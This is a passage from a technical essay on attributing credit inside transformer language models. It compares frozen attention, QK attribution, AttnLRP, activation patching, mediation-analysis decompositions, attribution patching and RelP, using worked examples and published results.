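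AttnLRP also inherits the half rule's grouping problem. The paper tested an attention network without softmax, trained on images of digits, and computed the product of query, key and content in two mathematically equivalent orders. AttnLRP's credits for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79.

### Three methods on subject–verb agreement

Arras and colleagues tested whether attributions in transformers find the word that determines a verb's form. They collected 29,000 ordinary English sentences and had each method explain the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms. The correct answer was the verb's subject, which a parser had identified. They compared AttnLRP with standard LRP and ALTI-Logit, which both freeze attention. ALTI-Logit traces credit through attention but stops when it reaches the output of an MLP.

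The table shows how often the subject was among the two tokens with the most credit. They did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT.

| Model | ALTI-Logit (frozen) | LRP (frozen) | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 69% | 78% | 8% |
| BERT-large | – | 56% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | 87% | 74% | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 89% | 82% | 78% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69% | 69% | 88% | 24% |
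| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 75% | 89% | 24% |

AttnLRP performs best on Llama and better than LRP on BERT, but both methods with frozen attention beat it on GPT-2. The results for each family are largely the same on two other measures, the rank of the subject and its share of the positive credit. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the families differ when most of their components are so similar.

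On GPT-2 small, the two frozen methods differ by 13 percentage points, while LRP and AttnLRP differ by 3, so most of the variation there must come from something other than the treatment of attention. On Llama, both frozen methods are well behind, which looks more like an effect of the attention convention. But Llama has gated MLPs and the other models don't, so the methods may also differ in how they divide credit for the product in those MLPs.

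The test somewhat favours methods that credit content, because it counts credit for any word other than the subject as an error. A word between the subject and verb may help determine where the model looks, as Jumelet and colleagues argued for LSTMs. A method that traces credit through queries and keys could correctly credit that word and be penalised for it. But the subject also supplies a key, so tracing credit this way need not take credit away from the subject.

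### Explaining the pattern separately

Another option is to freeze the attention pattern while tracing content, then explain the attention scores in a second step. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this for GPT-2 small. In one prompt, "WebM" appears twice, and the model predicts the "M" after the second "Web". Tracing content showed that a single "M" feature at the first occurrence supplied 35% of the activation of a feature that promotes capital letters. Tracing the attention score then showed why the head attended to that position: a feature for "Web" at the current position matched a feature there indicating that the preceding token was "Web".

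Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed the approach for attribution graphs under the name QK attribution, after the query and key. Before softmax, the score is linear in the vector at the reading position and linear in the vector at the position it reads from. They write each vector as a sum of features, an intercept and an error, and multiply out the two sums. A feature a on the query side and a feature b on the key side then contribute

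f_a f_b · (u_aᵀ W_QK u_b),

where f is a feature's activation, u is its direction, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. These terms add up to the score, and the analyst reads them in order of size.

Expanding the attention score into terms that each pair a query component with a key component reports each interaction separately, so the credit for their product doesn't have to be split. However, some terms can be large without affecting the attention pattern. In a standard head, a query feature paired with the key side's intercept adds the same amount to the score at every key position, and softmax cancels it.

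To find out which heads need explaining, Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings. The part of an edge between features s and t that passes through attention is

Σ_h a_s a_t · (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · A_h(p_t, p_s),

where a is a feature's activation, v its direction, and p its position, and O_h and V_h are the matrices with which head h writes and reads content. The term for each head is its loading. An edge that spans many layers could pass through an enormous number of sequences of heads, so they extract features at every layer, and each edge then crosses only one. The price is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear.

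Analysts can't combine the two accounts into one ranking. A loading measures how much a source feature adds to a later feature at the actual attention pattern, while a QK attribution measures how much a pair of features adds to a score before softmax. A loading of 3 for "Sally" and a QK attribution of 2 for a matching pair therefore don't show that "Sally" mattered more. QK attribution adds the information that frozen attention omits, but it doesn't determine which value of λ to use when dividing credit for the product of pattern and content.

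On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, heads with high loadings combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-and-uncle feature on the earlier "Sally", but only where these heads used it to compute their attention scores. The model then predicted other common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. They suspect that without freezing, other heads start attending to "Sally" and compensate.

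Some heads behave differently only because their attention patterns differ. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. Its largest content term, which reads a line break and promotes another one, is the same as in a head that copies literally. Only the match between query and key differs, because this head matches sounds instead of tokens. An account of the content alone would describe the two heads identically.

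The content one head carries can also help determine another head's pattern. In another example from Luger and colleagues, a head attends strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". QK attribution points to a feature for Zambia at "a", which they found an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Freezing the later head's pattern would give no credit through this route to the query or to the content the earlier head supplied.

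### A multiple-choice question

In one of the prompts on which attribution graphs had failed, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers "B". With attention frozen, the graph traces the answer to features for the letter "B" in the list of options. The graph correctly shows where the letter came from, but it would look much the same if the model had chosen "B" at random.

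Kamath and colleagues examined the fairly small set of heads that carry these edges. The main key-side feature marks a correct answer. According to Luger and colleagues, it interacts with a query-side feature that signals the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The "correct answer" feature also interacts with the query-side intercept, which suggests that the heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for one.

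To test the account, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. In two further versions, they also added it to the tokens of option A or option C. They changed the feature only on the key side, so they moved it without moving the letters. They treat the resulting changes in the model's answer as validation of the mechanism.

The experiment shows that the feature matters, but not that it deserves more credit than the letter "B". Removing the letter from the content would presumably prevent the answer too. Which of them explains the answer depends on the alternative it is compared with. If the question had asked for the year of American independence, the same three letters would have been available, and mainly the pattern would have had to change. If the correct option had been labeled "D", the pattern could have stayed the same, but the content would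 have had to change. Someone asking why the model chose B over A is making the first comparison, for which frozen attention is the wrong convention.

The explanation is also incomplete. The "correct answer" feature seems to come from features that recognise 1945 as the end of the war, but errors in the extracted features obscured the inputs from other positions. The label may also be too narrow. When Luger and colleagues looked at the head's behaviour on ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head appears to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Different features play this role in different contexts, so "correct answer" fits this prompt but not the head's general behaviour.

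### Is a banana yellow?

The model answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it does this by recalling that bananas are yellow and then comparing that with the stated colour.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for correct answers, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. Tracing back from "No" led to a feature for false statements, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. The plausibility and discordance features both got much of their input from features at the word "banana", which were partly about bananas and partly about nouns in general. The features at "banana" varied a little between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

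The head loadings did explain them. One set of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carried the information from "banana" when the colour was yellow. Another set, the discordance heads, carried it when the colour was red. In the concordance heads, the pair of yellow and banana raised the attention score and the pair of red and banana lowered it. In the discordance heads, the signs were reversed. The colour determines which heads read from "banana", and each set turns what it reads into a different judgement.

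An analyst who froze the attention patterns and added up the heads' contributions would credit "banana" on both prompts and learn little about the role of the colour. As in the algebra above, the patterns change while the content stays nearly the same, here across two sets of heads.

Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation on the yellow prompt. They weakened a feature for yellow and added one for red on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took more steering than the reverse, perhaps because several heads check different aspects of a claim and the model answers "Yes" only if every check passes.

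The same heads seem to check sums. Given "18+5=23", the concordance heads attend more strongly from 23 to the 5, and if the 5 is replaced by a 6, the discordance heads attend more strongly instead. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum and then compared it with 23. The sum example makes coincidence less likely, although Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion about these heads preliminary.

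### The positions a head did not choose

QK attribution explains a position's score, but the position's weight also depends on the scores of other positions. If a position has a score of 3 and the only other position has a score of 5, the first position gets a weight of 0.12. If the other position's score drops to 0, the first position's weight rises to 0.95, but its QK attribution stays the same because nothing about its own score has changed.

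Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but have no automatic way to identify which competing positions mattered. Luger and colleagues add that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A the higher score. Studying one pair of positions at a time would miss such a rule.

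We can exactly attribute how much more attention one position gets than another. The difference between their scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights, so subtracting one position's QK attributions from the other's gives terms that add up to that logarithm. Terms that raise both scores equally cancel, because they don't change the ratio. But someone still has to choose which position to compare against, and a long prompt contains thousands of candidates.

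Position is also hard to credit, because the widely used rotary embeddings change how queries and keys match depending on where the tokens are. Part of the attention score therefore reflects information that no feature represents. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing relevance-propagation methods for transformers overlook positional encoding, which violates conservation and loses a distinct kind of relevance. When position affects only the attention pattern, a method that freezes the pattern can't give position any credit.

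Features may not be the best units for this task either. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025) starts from the query–key matrices and isolates low-dimensional signals, sent between components, that provably have a causal effect on attention patterns.

### Following both routes at once

Two methods from 2026 trace credit through pattern and content together, so each needs a rule for dividing credit between the two. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) work backward from an output and pass credit at each attention head to the earlier components that supplied its inputs. One version of their method sends credit only through the keys. The other gives a third each to the keys, the queries and the content, which is the Shapley split for three ungrouped factors.

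The test compared two versions, one with keys only and one with all three routes, on 100 sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Alice". Each version was run with three ways of handling the other steps. The correct name received the most credit in 1–21% of sentences with keys only and in 51–97% with all three routes. Part of that gap comes from a marker at the start of the text that attracts attention without carrying much information. Leaving the marker out raises the ranges to 38–58% and 98–99%.

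Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to missing information, which seems right, but they didn't test frozen attention. Frozen attention follows only the content route, which their restricted version leaves out. A content-only version might also have ranked "Alice" first, because the model copies the name from there.

Frozen attention would have missed a different part of the mechanism, because it gives no credit to the query route. Earlier work on this task found heads that copy a name to the output, and others that change the copying heads' queries to steer them away from the repeated name, "Bob". When Chen and colleagues traced the copying heads' inputs, the steering heads appeared on the query route in all 300 tests, with a median rank of 1.

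One way to measure how strongly a component affects an attention pattern is to take the standard deviation of its contributions to the scores across positions. A component that raises every score equally then counts as having no effect, which is correct because positions compete for attention and an equal increase leaves the pattern unchanged. However, the standard deviation can't be used to tell which position lost weight to which.

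Suzuki and colleagues use integrated gradients instead of fixed shares. They apply the method to the whole attention module, so the pattern and content change together along the path. Their best baseline gives every position the same vector, so the pattern starts uniform and sharpens along the path. The model's computation determines how far the pattern lags behind the content, as it does for gates under conductance. The method assigns credit to tokens without dividing it between pattern and content, but the same kind of path can be applied to the two-position example.

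The table does this with no intercepts and with token vectors that start at zero, and compares the result with the other conventions. The output to explain is 4.6.

| Convention | Content | Queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |
| Straight path from zero | 3.63 | 0.97 | 4.60 |
| AttnLRP | 2.30 | 0.40 | 2.70 |
| A third for each factor | 1.53 | 3.07 | 4.60 |
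| Gradient times input | 4.60 | 1.58 | 6.18 |

The content gets more credit than the queries and keys under every convention except equal thirds. Comparisons with components outside the head depend more on the convention. If another component adds 3 directly to the same answer's score, it ranks below the head's content under frozen attention, the straight path and gradient times input, but above it under AttnLRP and equal thirds.

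## Do interventions avoid the choice?

Changing a component and measuring what happens does not avoid the choice of how to divide credit. If overwriting a gate lowers the output by 3.5, that is a fact about the network, but the experimenter must decide what state the rest of the network is in when the gate changes. For a product, that decision has the same effect as choosing λ.

### Patching in two directions

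The standard experiment is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with its saved value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component helps process the landmark. The result reveals nothing about components that only recognise English or a statement about location, because the prompts differ only in the landmark.

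The full run is the one that shows the behaviour, and the baseline run is the one it is compared with. Noising copies a component's baseline value into the full run to find out what breaks the behaviour. Denoising copies a component's full-run value into the baseline run to find out what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient, and they warn that neither result implies the other.

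The table applies both directions to the running example, where the gate rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the signal from 1 to 5.

| Patch | Output before | Output after | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising the gate | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Noising the signal | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Denoising the gate | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Denoising the signal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Noising credits each factor with its own term plus the whole interaction term, as gradient times input does. Denoising credits each factor with only its own term. Averaging the noising and denoising results gives 2.1 for the gate and 2.2 for the signal, which are their Shapley values.

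The average of the noising and denoising effects matches the Shapley value only for products of two factors. Suppose the product of query, key and content is 12 and each factor's baseline is zero. Noising any one factor lowers the output by 12, and denoising any one factor alone does nothing, so the average is 6 for each factor. The Shapley value is 4, because it also counts the orders in which a factor is switched second of three, and neither noising nor denoising a single factor tests that case.

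Noising and denoising both put the signal ahead of the gate by 0.1, because noising adds the same interaction term to both effects. The direction matters more when we compare the gate and the signal with components outside the product. A component that adds 2 directly to the output has an effect of 2 in either direction, so it ranks below the gate and the signal under noising and above them under denoising. The ranking reverses even though both experiments measure their effects exactly.

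Reporting effects as fractions can hide the problem. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the quality of answers, supports both noising and denoising and divides each effect by the original difference between two answers' scores. A value of 1.0 means that the patch removes the model's preference. On this scale the gate would get 0.81 under noising and 0.16 under denoising, and neither number is its share of the output.

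Researchers disagree about which direction to prefer. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, considers evidence that a component is sufficient much stronger than evidence that it matters, although he finds both informative. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, chose noising because automatic circuit-finding methods tend to noise progressively more of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that varying the metrics and methods could change the interpretation, but it tested only denoising and left the comparison of directions to future work. For a product with a zero baseline, strictly preferring sufficiency would assign no effect to either factor.

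### The interaction term in mediation analysis

Statisticians faced the same problem in causal mediation analysis, the study of how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. *PatchLens* (2026) describes activation patching as causal mediation analysis applied to a network's activations.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines the natural direct effect as the change in outcome when the treatment changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without treatment. The natural indirect effect is the change in outcome when there is no treatment but the mediator takes the value it would have had with treatment. In the running example, the treatment is the switch from the baseline prompt to the full prompt, and the mediator is the gate. The indirect effect is then 0.7, the same as the effect of denoising the gate. The direct effect,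 which passes through the signal, is 0.8. Their sum is 2.8 less than the total effect.

Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse transition. In the example, switching back to the baseline prompt while the gate stays at 0.9 changes the output from 4.5 to 0.9, a direct effect of −3.6. The total effect is therefore 0.7 − (−3.6) = 4.3. In a linear model, reversing a transition changes only the sign of its direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

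The gap between the total effect and the sum of the direct and indirect effects can be as large as the total effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a similar example of a drug that must first activate certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them, so both effects are zero even though the drug works.

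One solution is to report the interaction separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* presents a four-way decomposition proposed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. One part, the mediated interaction, is the treatment's effect when the mediator has its treated value minus the treatment's effect when the mediator has its untreated value. In the example this is (4.5 − 0.9) − (1.0 − 0.2) = 2.8, which is ΔgΔs. The indirect effect of 0.7 is another part. The other two, the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction, divide the remaining 0.8 depending on an arbitrary reference level for the mediator, which doesn't affect the mediated interaction. The 0.8 is all controlled direct effect if the reference gate is 0.2, and all reference interaction if it is 0.

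Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, observe that analysts often treat this term as a nuisance and argue that it can be clinically important. For a network, the term measures how much of the behaviour requires both changes, which is useful to know even without dividing the term between them.

Pearl also explains why someone might want one effect rather than another. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. A manufacturer who wants to eliminate the headaches needs to know how well the drug would work if patients took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug, which is the natural direct effect. Similarly, someone who plans to delete a component from a network needs the noising result, and someone who plans to insert its activation on other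 prompts needs the denoising result. The planned action determines which number is relevant, but that number still isn't a share of credit.

### Components that need or replace each other

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with two simple circuits. In an AND circuit, the behaviour requires both components, A and B, so noising either one breaks it. Denoising only one does not restore it, because the other is still at its baseline. In an OR circuit, either component is enough, so denoising either one restores the behaviour and noising only one has no effect.

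We can write these circuits as formulas in which a and b are 0 at baseline and 1 in the full run. AND is ab and OR is a + b − ab, so the interaction term is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

| Arrangement | Formula | Noising either one | Denoising either one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| OR | a + b − ab | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sum | (a + b)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

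The Shapley value is the same in all three cases, although deleting A has very different consequences in each. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the interaction term, so patching in both directions distinguishes the three arrangements. With more than two components, this difference is the sum of all the interaction terms that involve the patched component, and positive and negative terms can cancel.

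Patching results also depend on where a component sits in the network. In a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved activation already reflects everything before it. A large denoising effect therefore doesn't show that the component produced the behaviour without relying on earlier ones.

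They advise using similar prompts for exploration, partly because this makes denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. The algebra suggests why. If the two prompts produce the same gate and differ only in the signal, Δg is zero and so is the interaction term. Noising and denoising then both credit the signal with the whole change. But the experiment can't detect the gate, however much the behaviour depends on it.

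OR-like arrangements are harder to handle with deletion. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock would have shattered it. The effect is overdetermined, so removing one rock changes nothing. Similarly, if two neurons each push a later component close to its maximum, neither will appear to matter when they are noised one at a time. Mueller warns that some kinds of behaviour may have more redundant causes than others, so this method could systematically miss particular types of features.

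A related case is preemption, where a second cause acts only if the first one fails. Researchers have found backup attention heads that start doing a task when the usual head stops. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, noising a head that directly adds 10 to a score would lower the score by only 3, so the head would rank below a component that adds 5 and has no backup.

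Mueller recommends both deleting components when they are active and injecting high activations when they are not. If the usual head keeps a backup head inactive in the full run, copying the backup's activation from that run into the baseline run would not reveal the backup's role. Injecting a high activation could reveal it, as could deleting the usual head first. Testing every combination of components is infeasible, so Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise.

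It is unclear how often redundancy hides a component completely. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each remains detectable. Backup heads are better documented, but they compensate only partly, so they make the usual head look less important without hiding it.

### Why a share of the output does not predict an ablation

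Researchers sometimes judge the half rule by how well it predicts the results of ablations, which are experiments that remove a component. In a gated MLP, it shouldn't predict those results exactly, even when it works as intended.

Treat the sigmoid inside Swish as a constant, as RelP does, and let one component supply a fraction p of the gate's input and the same fraction of the signal. Setting the component to zero leaves 1 − p of each factor, so the output falls to (1 − p)² of its original value. The loss is

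1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

The half rule credits the component with p/2 through the gate and p/2 through the signal, for a total of p. Gradient times input credits it with 2p. Inserting the component with everything else at zero produces p².

| Fraction supplied (p) | Inserted alone | Half rule | Loss when removed | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
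| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If a component supplies a fraction p of each factor, the plain gradient's error in predicting the effect of removing it is p² as a fraction of the product, and the half rule's error is p − p². The gradient is therefore more accurate whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the gradient is nearly right and the half rule is off by almost half. When one component supplies everything, the half rule is exact and the gradient predicts twice the actual effect.

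The half rule still correctly measures a component's share of the output, which is different from the effect of removing it. The share is p, the average of the insertion and removal effects, and is also the component's Shapley value with a baseline of zero. If ten components each supply a tenth, their shares add up to 1. Their separate removal effects add up to 1.9 because each pair's interaction is counted once for each member, although removing all ten together loses only 1. A ranking can therefore depend on which measure we use. For example, a direct path worth 0.15 ranks above a component with p = 0.1 by share but below it by removal effect.

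Treating the sigmoid as a constant adds a separate error. In a SwiGLU neuron with a gate input of 2, removing a component with p = 0.1 lowers the output by 21%, rather than the 19% calculated with a constant sigmoid, because the sigmoid also falls.

The same arithmetic applies to sets of components. Arora and colleagues evaluate a circuit in two ways. To test faithfulness, they replace the activations of everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. To test what they call completeness, they replace the activations of the circuit itself, and little of the behaviour should remain. Suppose the circuit supplies 80% of both factors of a frozen gated neuron and the replacement value is zero. The half rule gives the circuit 80% of the credit. Its faithfulness is 0.8² = 64%, and removing it leaves 0.2² = 4%, but neither result would mean that the credit was wrong.

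### Approximating patches with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching approximates all of these experiments at once. For a component n, it estimates the effect of noising as

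(n_baseline − n_full) · ∂L/∂n,

where L is the chosen measure of the output and the gradient comes from the full run. The method needs two forward runs, one for each prompt, and one backward pass for the gradients. Nanda estimates that this makes patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt about 30,000 times faster in GPT-2 XL.

Attribution patching's approximation is exact when only one factor of a product changes, so it follows the same convention as the patching direction it approximates. With the gradient from the full run, the gate's estimated effect is −0.7 × 5 = −3.5. Nanda's version approximates denoising and takes the gradient from the baseline run, which gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The estimate is wrong when both factors change together, for instance because one component feeds both. With p = 0.1 it exceeds the true removal effect by only 5%, but with p = 1 it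 is twice as large as the true effect. Nanda reports a similar pattern in general, with decent results for small pieces such as one head's output and bad results for the model's whole internal state at a position.

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but get a low estimate, and found two main causes of these misses. They consider misses more serious than overestimates, because a researcher can catch overestimates by checking the top-ranked components with real patches, but would have to check all the other components to find a miss.

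#### Saturated attention

Softmax is almost flat when one position receives nearly all the attention, so its gradient is close to zero even if a large change in a query or key would move the attention elsewhere. Suppose a head reads from two positions whose values are 5 and 1, and the first position's score is higher by 5, which gives it a weight of 0.993. If a different query reverses the score difference, that weight falls to 0.007 and the output falls by 3.95. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.27.

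Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only from the weights onward. In the example, this gives the correct value of 3.95. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

They tested the repair on Pythia-12B, an open language model, with one prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China. Plain attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large true effects and often changed the attention considerably. The repair removed most of these errors.

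#### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total effect is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes the estimated total to 0.1, which could move the component far down a ranking by effect size.

The proposed repair, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, calculates the estimate each time, and averages the absolute values. Blocking a layer on the indirect path disrupts the cancellation. The method needs an extra backward pass for each layer. Of the three neurons with the most serious misses that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects more than five times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so its indirect effects may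 have cancelled each other.

The benefit shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. They recommend both repairs for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention repair for queries and keys, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

#### What the repairs leave open

Both repairs aim to reproduce the ranking that noising would give, so they reduce approximation error without changing how noising treats interactions. Kramár and colleagues tested an alternative in which a technical setting does change that treatment. It noises random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't. If each component enters a subset with probability r, the signal is at its baseline in a fraction r of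 the comparisons, and the gate's expected effect in the running example is 0.7 × (5 − 4r). This approaches 3.5, the noising result, as r approaches 0, and equals 2.1, the even split, when r = 0.5. Kramár and colleagues describe the departure from noising as a bias proportional to r. For a product, choosing r sets λ to 1 − r.

Normalisation requires a similar choice. For large components, Nanda recommended treating the scale factor as a constant, which is the signal-take-all rule. Kramár and colleagues expected this to improve the estimates but did not test it thoroughly.

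The tests measured how well the methods find the most important components, not how accurately the methods estimate the size of each effect. The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their feed-forward layers have no gates, so the results do not show how much error the products in a gated MLP would add.

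## How often does the convention change which component is named?

Conventions can assign components very different amounts of credit but still rank them in the same order, and the ranking matters most when identifying which component was responsible. The algebra gives an exact condition for when the ranking can change. It is harder to establish how often it changes in real models, because most published comparisons vary several things at once.

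### The condition for a rank reversal

Call the gate's own term a, the signal's own term b and the interaction term c. As noted at the start, some division of c reverses the order exactly when the gap between a and b is smaller than the size of c. Comparing the gate's credit, a + λc, with the signal's, b + (1 − λ)c, also shows where the order changes. For a positive c, the gate leads when

λ > (1 + (b − a)/c) / 2.

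In the running example, a = 0.7, b = 0.8 and c = 2.8, so the threshold is about 0.52, as given earlier. If b were 4, the threshold would be 1.09, which is above 1, so no division could rank the gate first.

An even split adds c/2 to both factors, so it ranks them by their own terms, as noising does. Only a rule that favours one factor, such as signal-take-all, can reverse that order.

Most commonly used methods therefore disagree about how a factor compares with components outside the product. Whether an outside component with contribution d ranks above the gate depends on λ when d is between a and a + c, here between 0.7 and 3.5.

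### Reporting a range instead of a number

A researcher can avoid choosing λ by reporting the range of credit each component can receive, which is 0.7 to 3.5 for the gate and 0.8 to 3.6 for the signal. This works for any number of components. A component's lowest possible credit is its own term plus all the negative interaction terms it takes part in, and its highest is its own term plus all the positive ones. If two components' ranges don't overlap, their order is the same under every division. If the ranges do overlap, some division reverses the order, because a shared positive term can go entirely to one component and a shared negative term entirely to the other.

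For a single product of two factors, denoising and noising give the two ends of the range of possible credit. In a larger network, the difference between them can be smaller than that range. For example, a component with interaction terms of +2 and −2 gets the same credit from both methods, although its range is 4 wide.

Computing the full range requires every interaction term, and a language model has too many to measure. With attention heads and MLP layers as the components, GPT-2 small has 32,491 links, which form 528 million pairs alone. Even patching each link in both directions takes about 65,000 runs per prompt pair. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one run per link is feasible for GPT-2 but not for larger models with about a million links. Attribution patching can approximate both directions with one backward pass on each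 of the two prompts.

The range may also be too wide to be useful. With a baseline of zero, each factor's range runs from zero to the whole product, so two factors of the same product can't be ranked.

### How large are the interaction terms?

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured interactions between neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that take two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12, which gives the interaction of every pair directly.

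Large interactions between neurons were rare. Only 4 of 726 pairs in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 726 in Llama-3.2-1B and 11 of 660 in Gemma-3-1B exceeded the threshold of at least 5% of the whole group's effect. But many small interactions can add up, and subsets had on average about 20% less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects. Each neuron is itself the product of a gate and a signal, and the experiment does not measure the interaction between those two.

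Larger components can also have interactions of both signs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examined the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small on a task of completing a span of years. In four of the six pairs, each layer was less effective without the other. In the other two, which pair the third layer with the second and with the fourth, each layer mattered more without the other. The second and fourth layers therefore have interaction terms of both signs, and patching them in both directions would understate their ranges.

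Large interactions seem to be common in attention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head that splits its attention evenly between two positions with the same content. Removing one attention score changes nothing, because softmax moves the weight to the other position, but removing both changes the output. If the output is 1 with either score present and 0 with neither, each score has an own term of 1 and the interaction term is −1, so each could get any credit from 0 to 1. Among the most important 1% of attention weights, they found this pattern in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset.

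### What RelP changes, and where it helps

RelP is attribution patching with a modified gradient. It applies the half rule in gated MLPs and treats the normalisation scale and the squashed factor inside activation functions such as Swish as constants. It can also freeze the attention pattern.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how closely RelP's scores match those from activation patching. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with one of two names, and the names swap roles between the two prompts in each pair. They did not freeze attention. The table shows the correlation with patching for MLP layer outputs.

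| Model | Gated MLP | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | no | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | no | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 large | no | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | no | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | no | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | yes | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | yes | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | yes | 0.910 | 0.952 |

The half rule can't explain the rise from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large, because GPT-2 has no gated MLPs. The correlation rose by at least 0.44 in every model without gated MLPs and by at most 0.26 in the models with them. Attribution patching left less room for improvement in Gemma2-2B, but not in Qwen2-7B, where RelP's correlation reached only 0.622.

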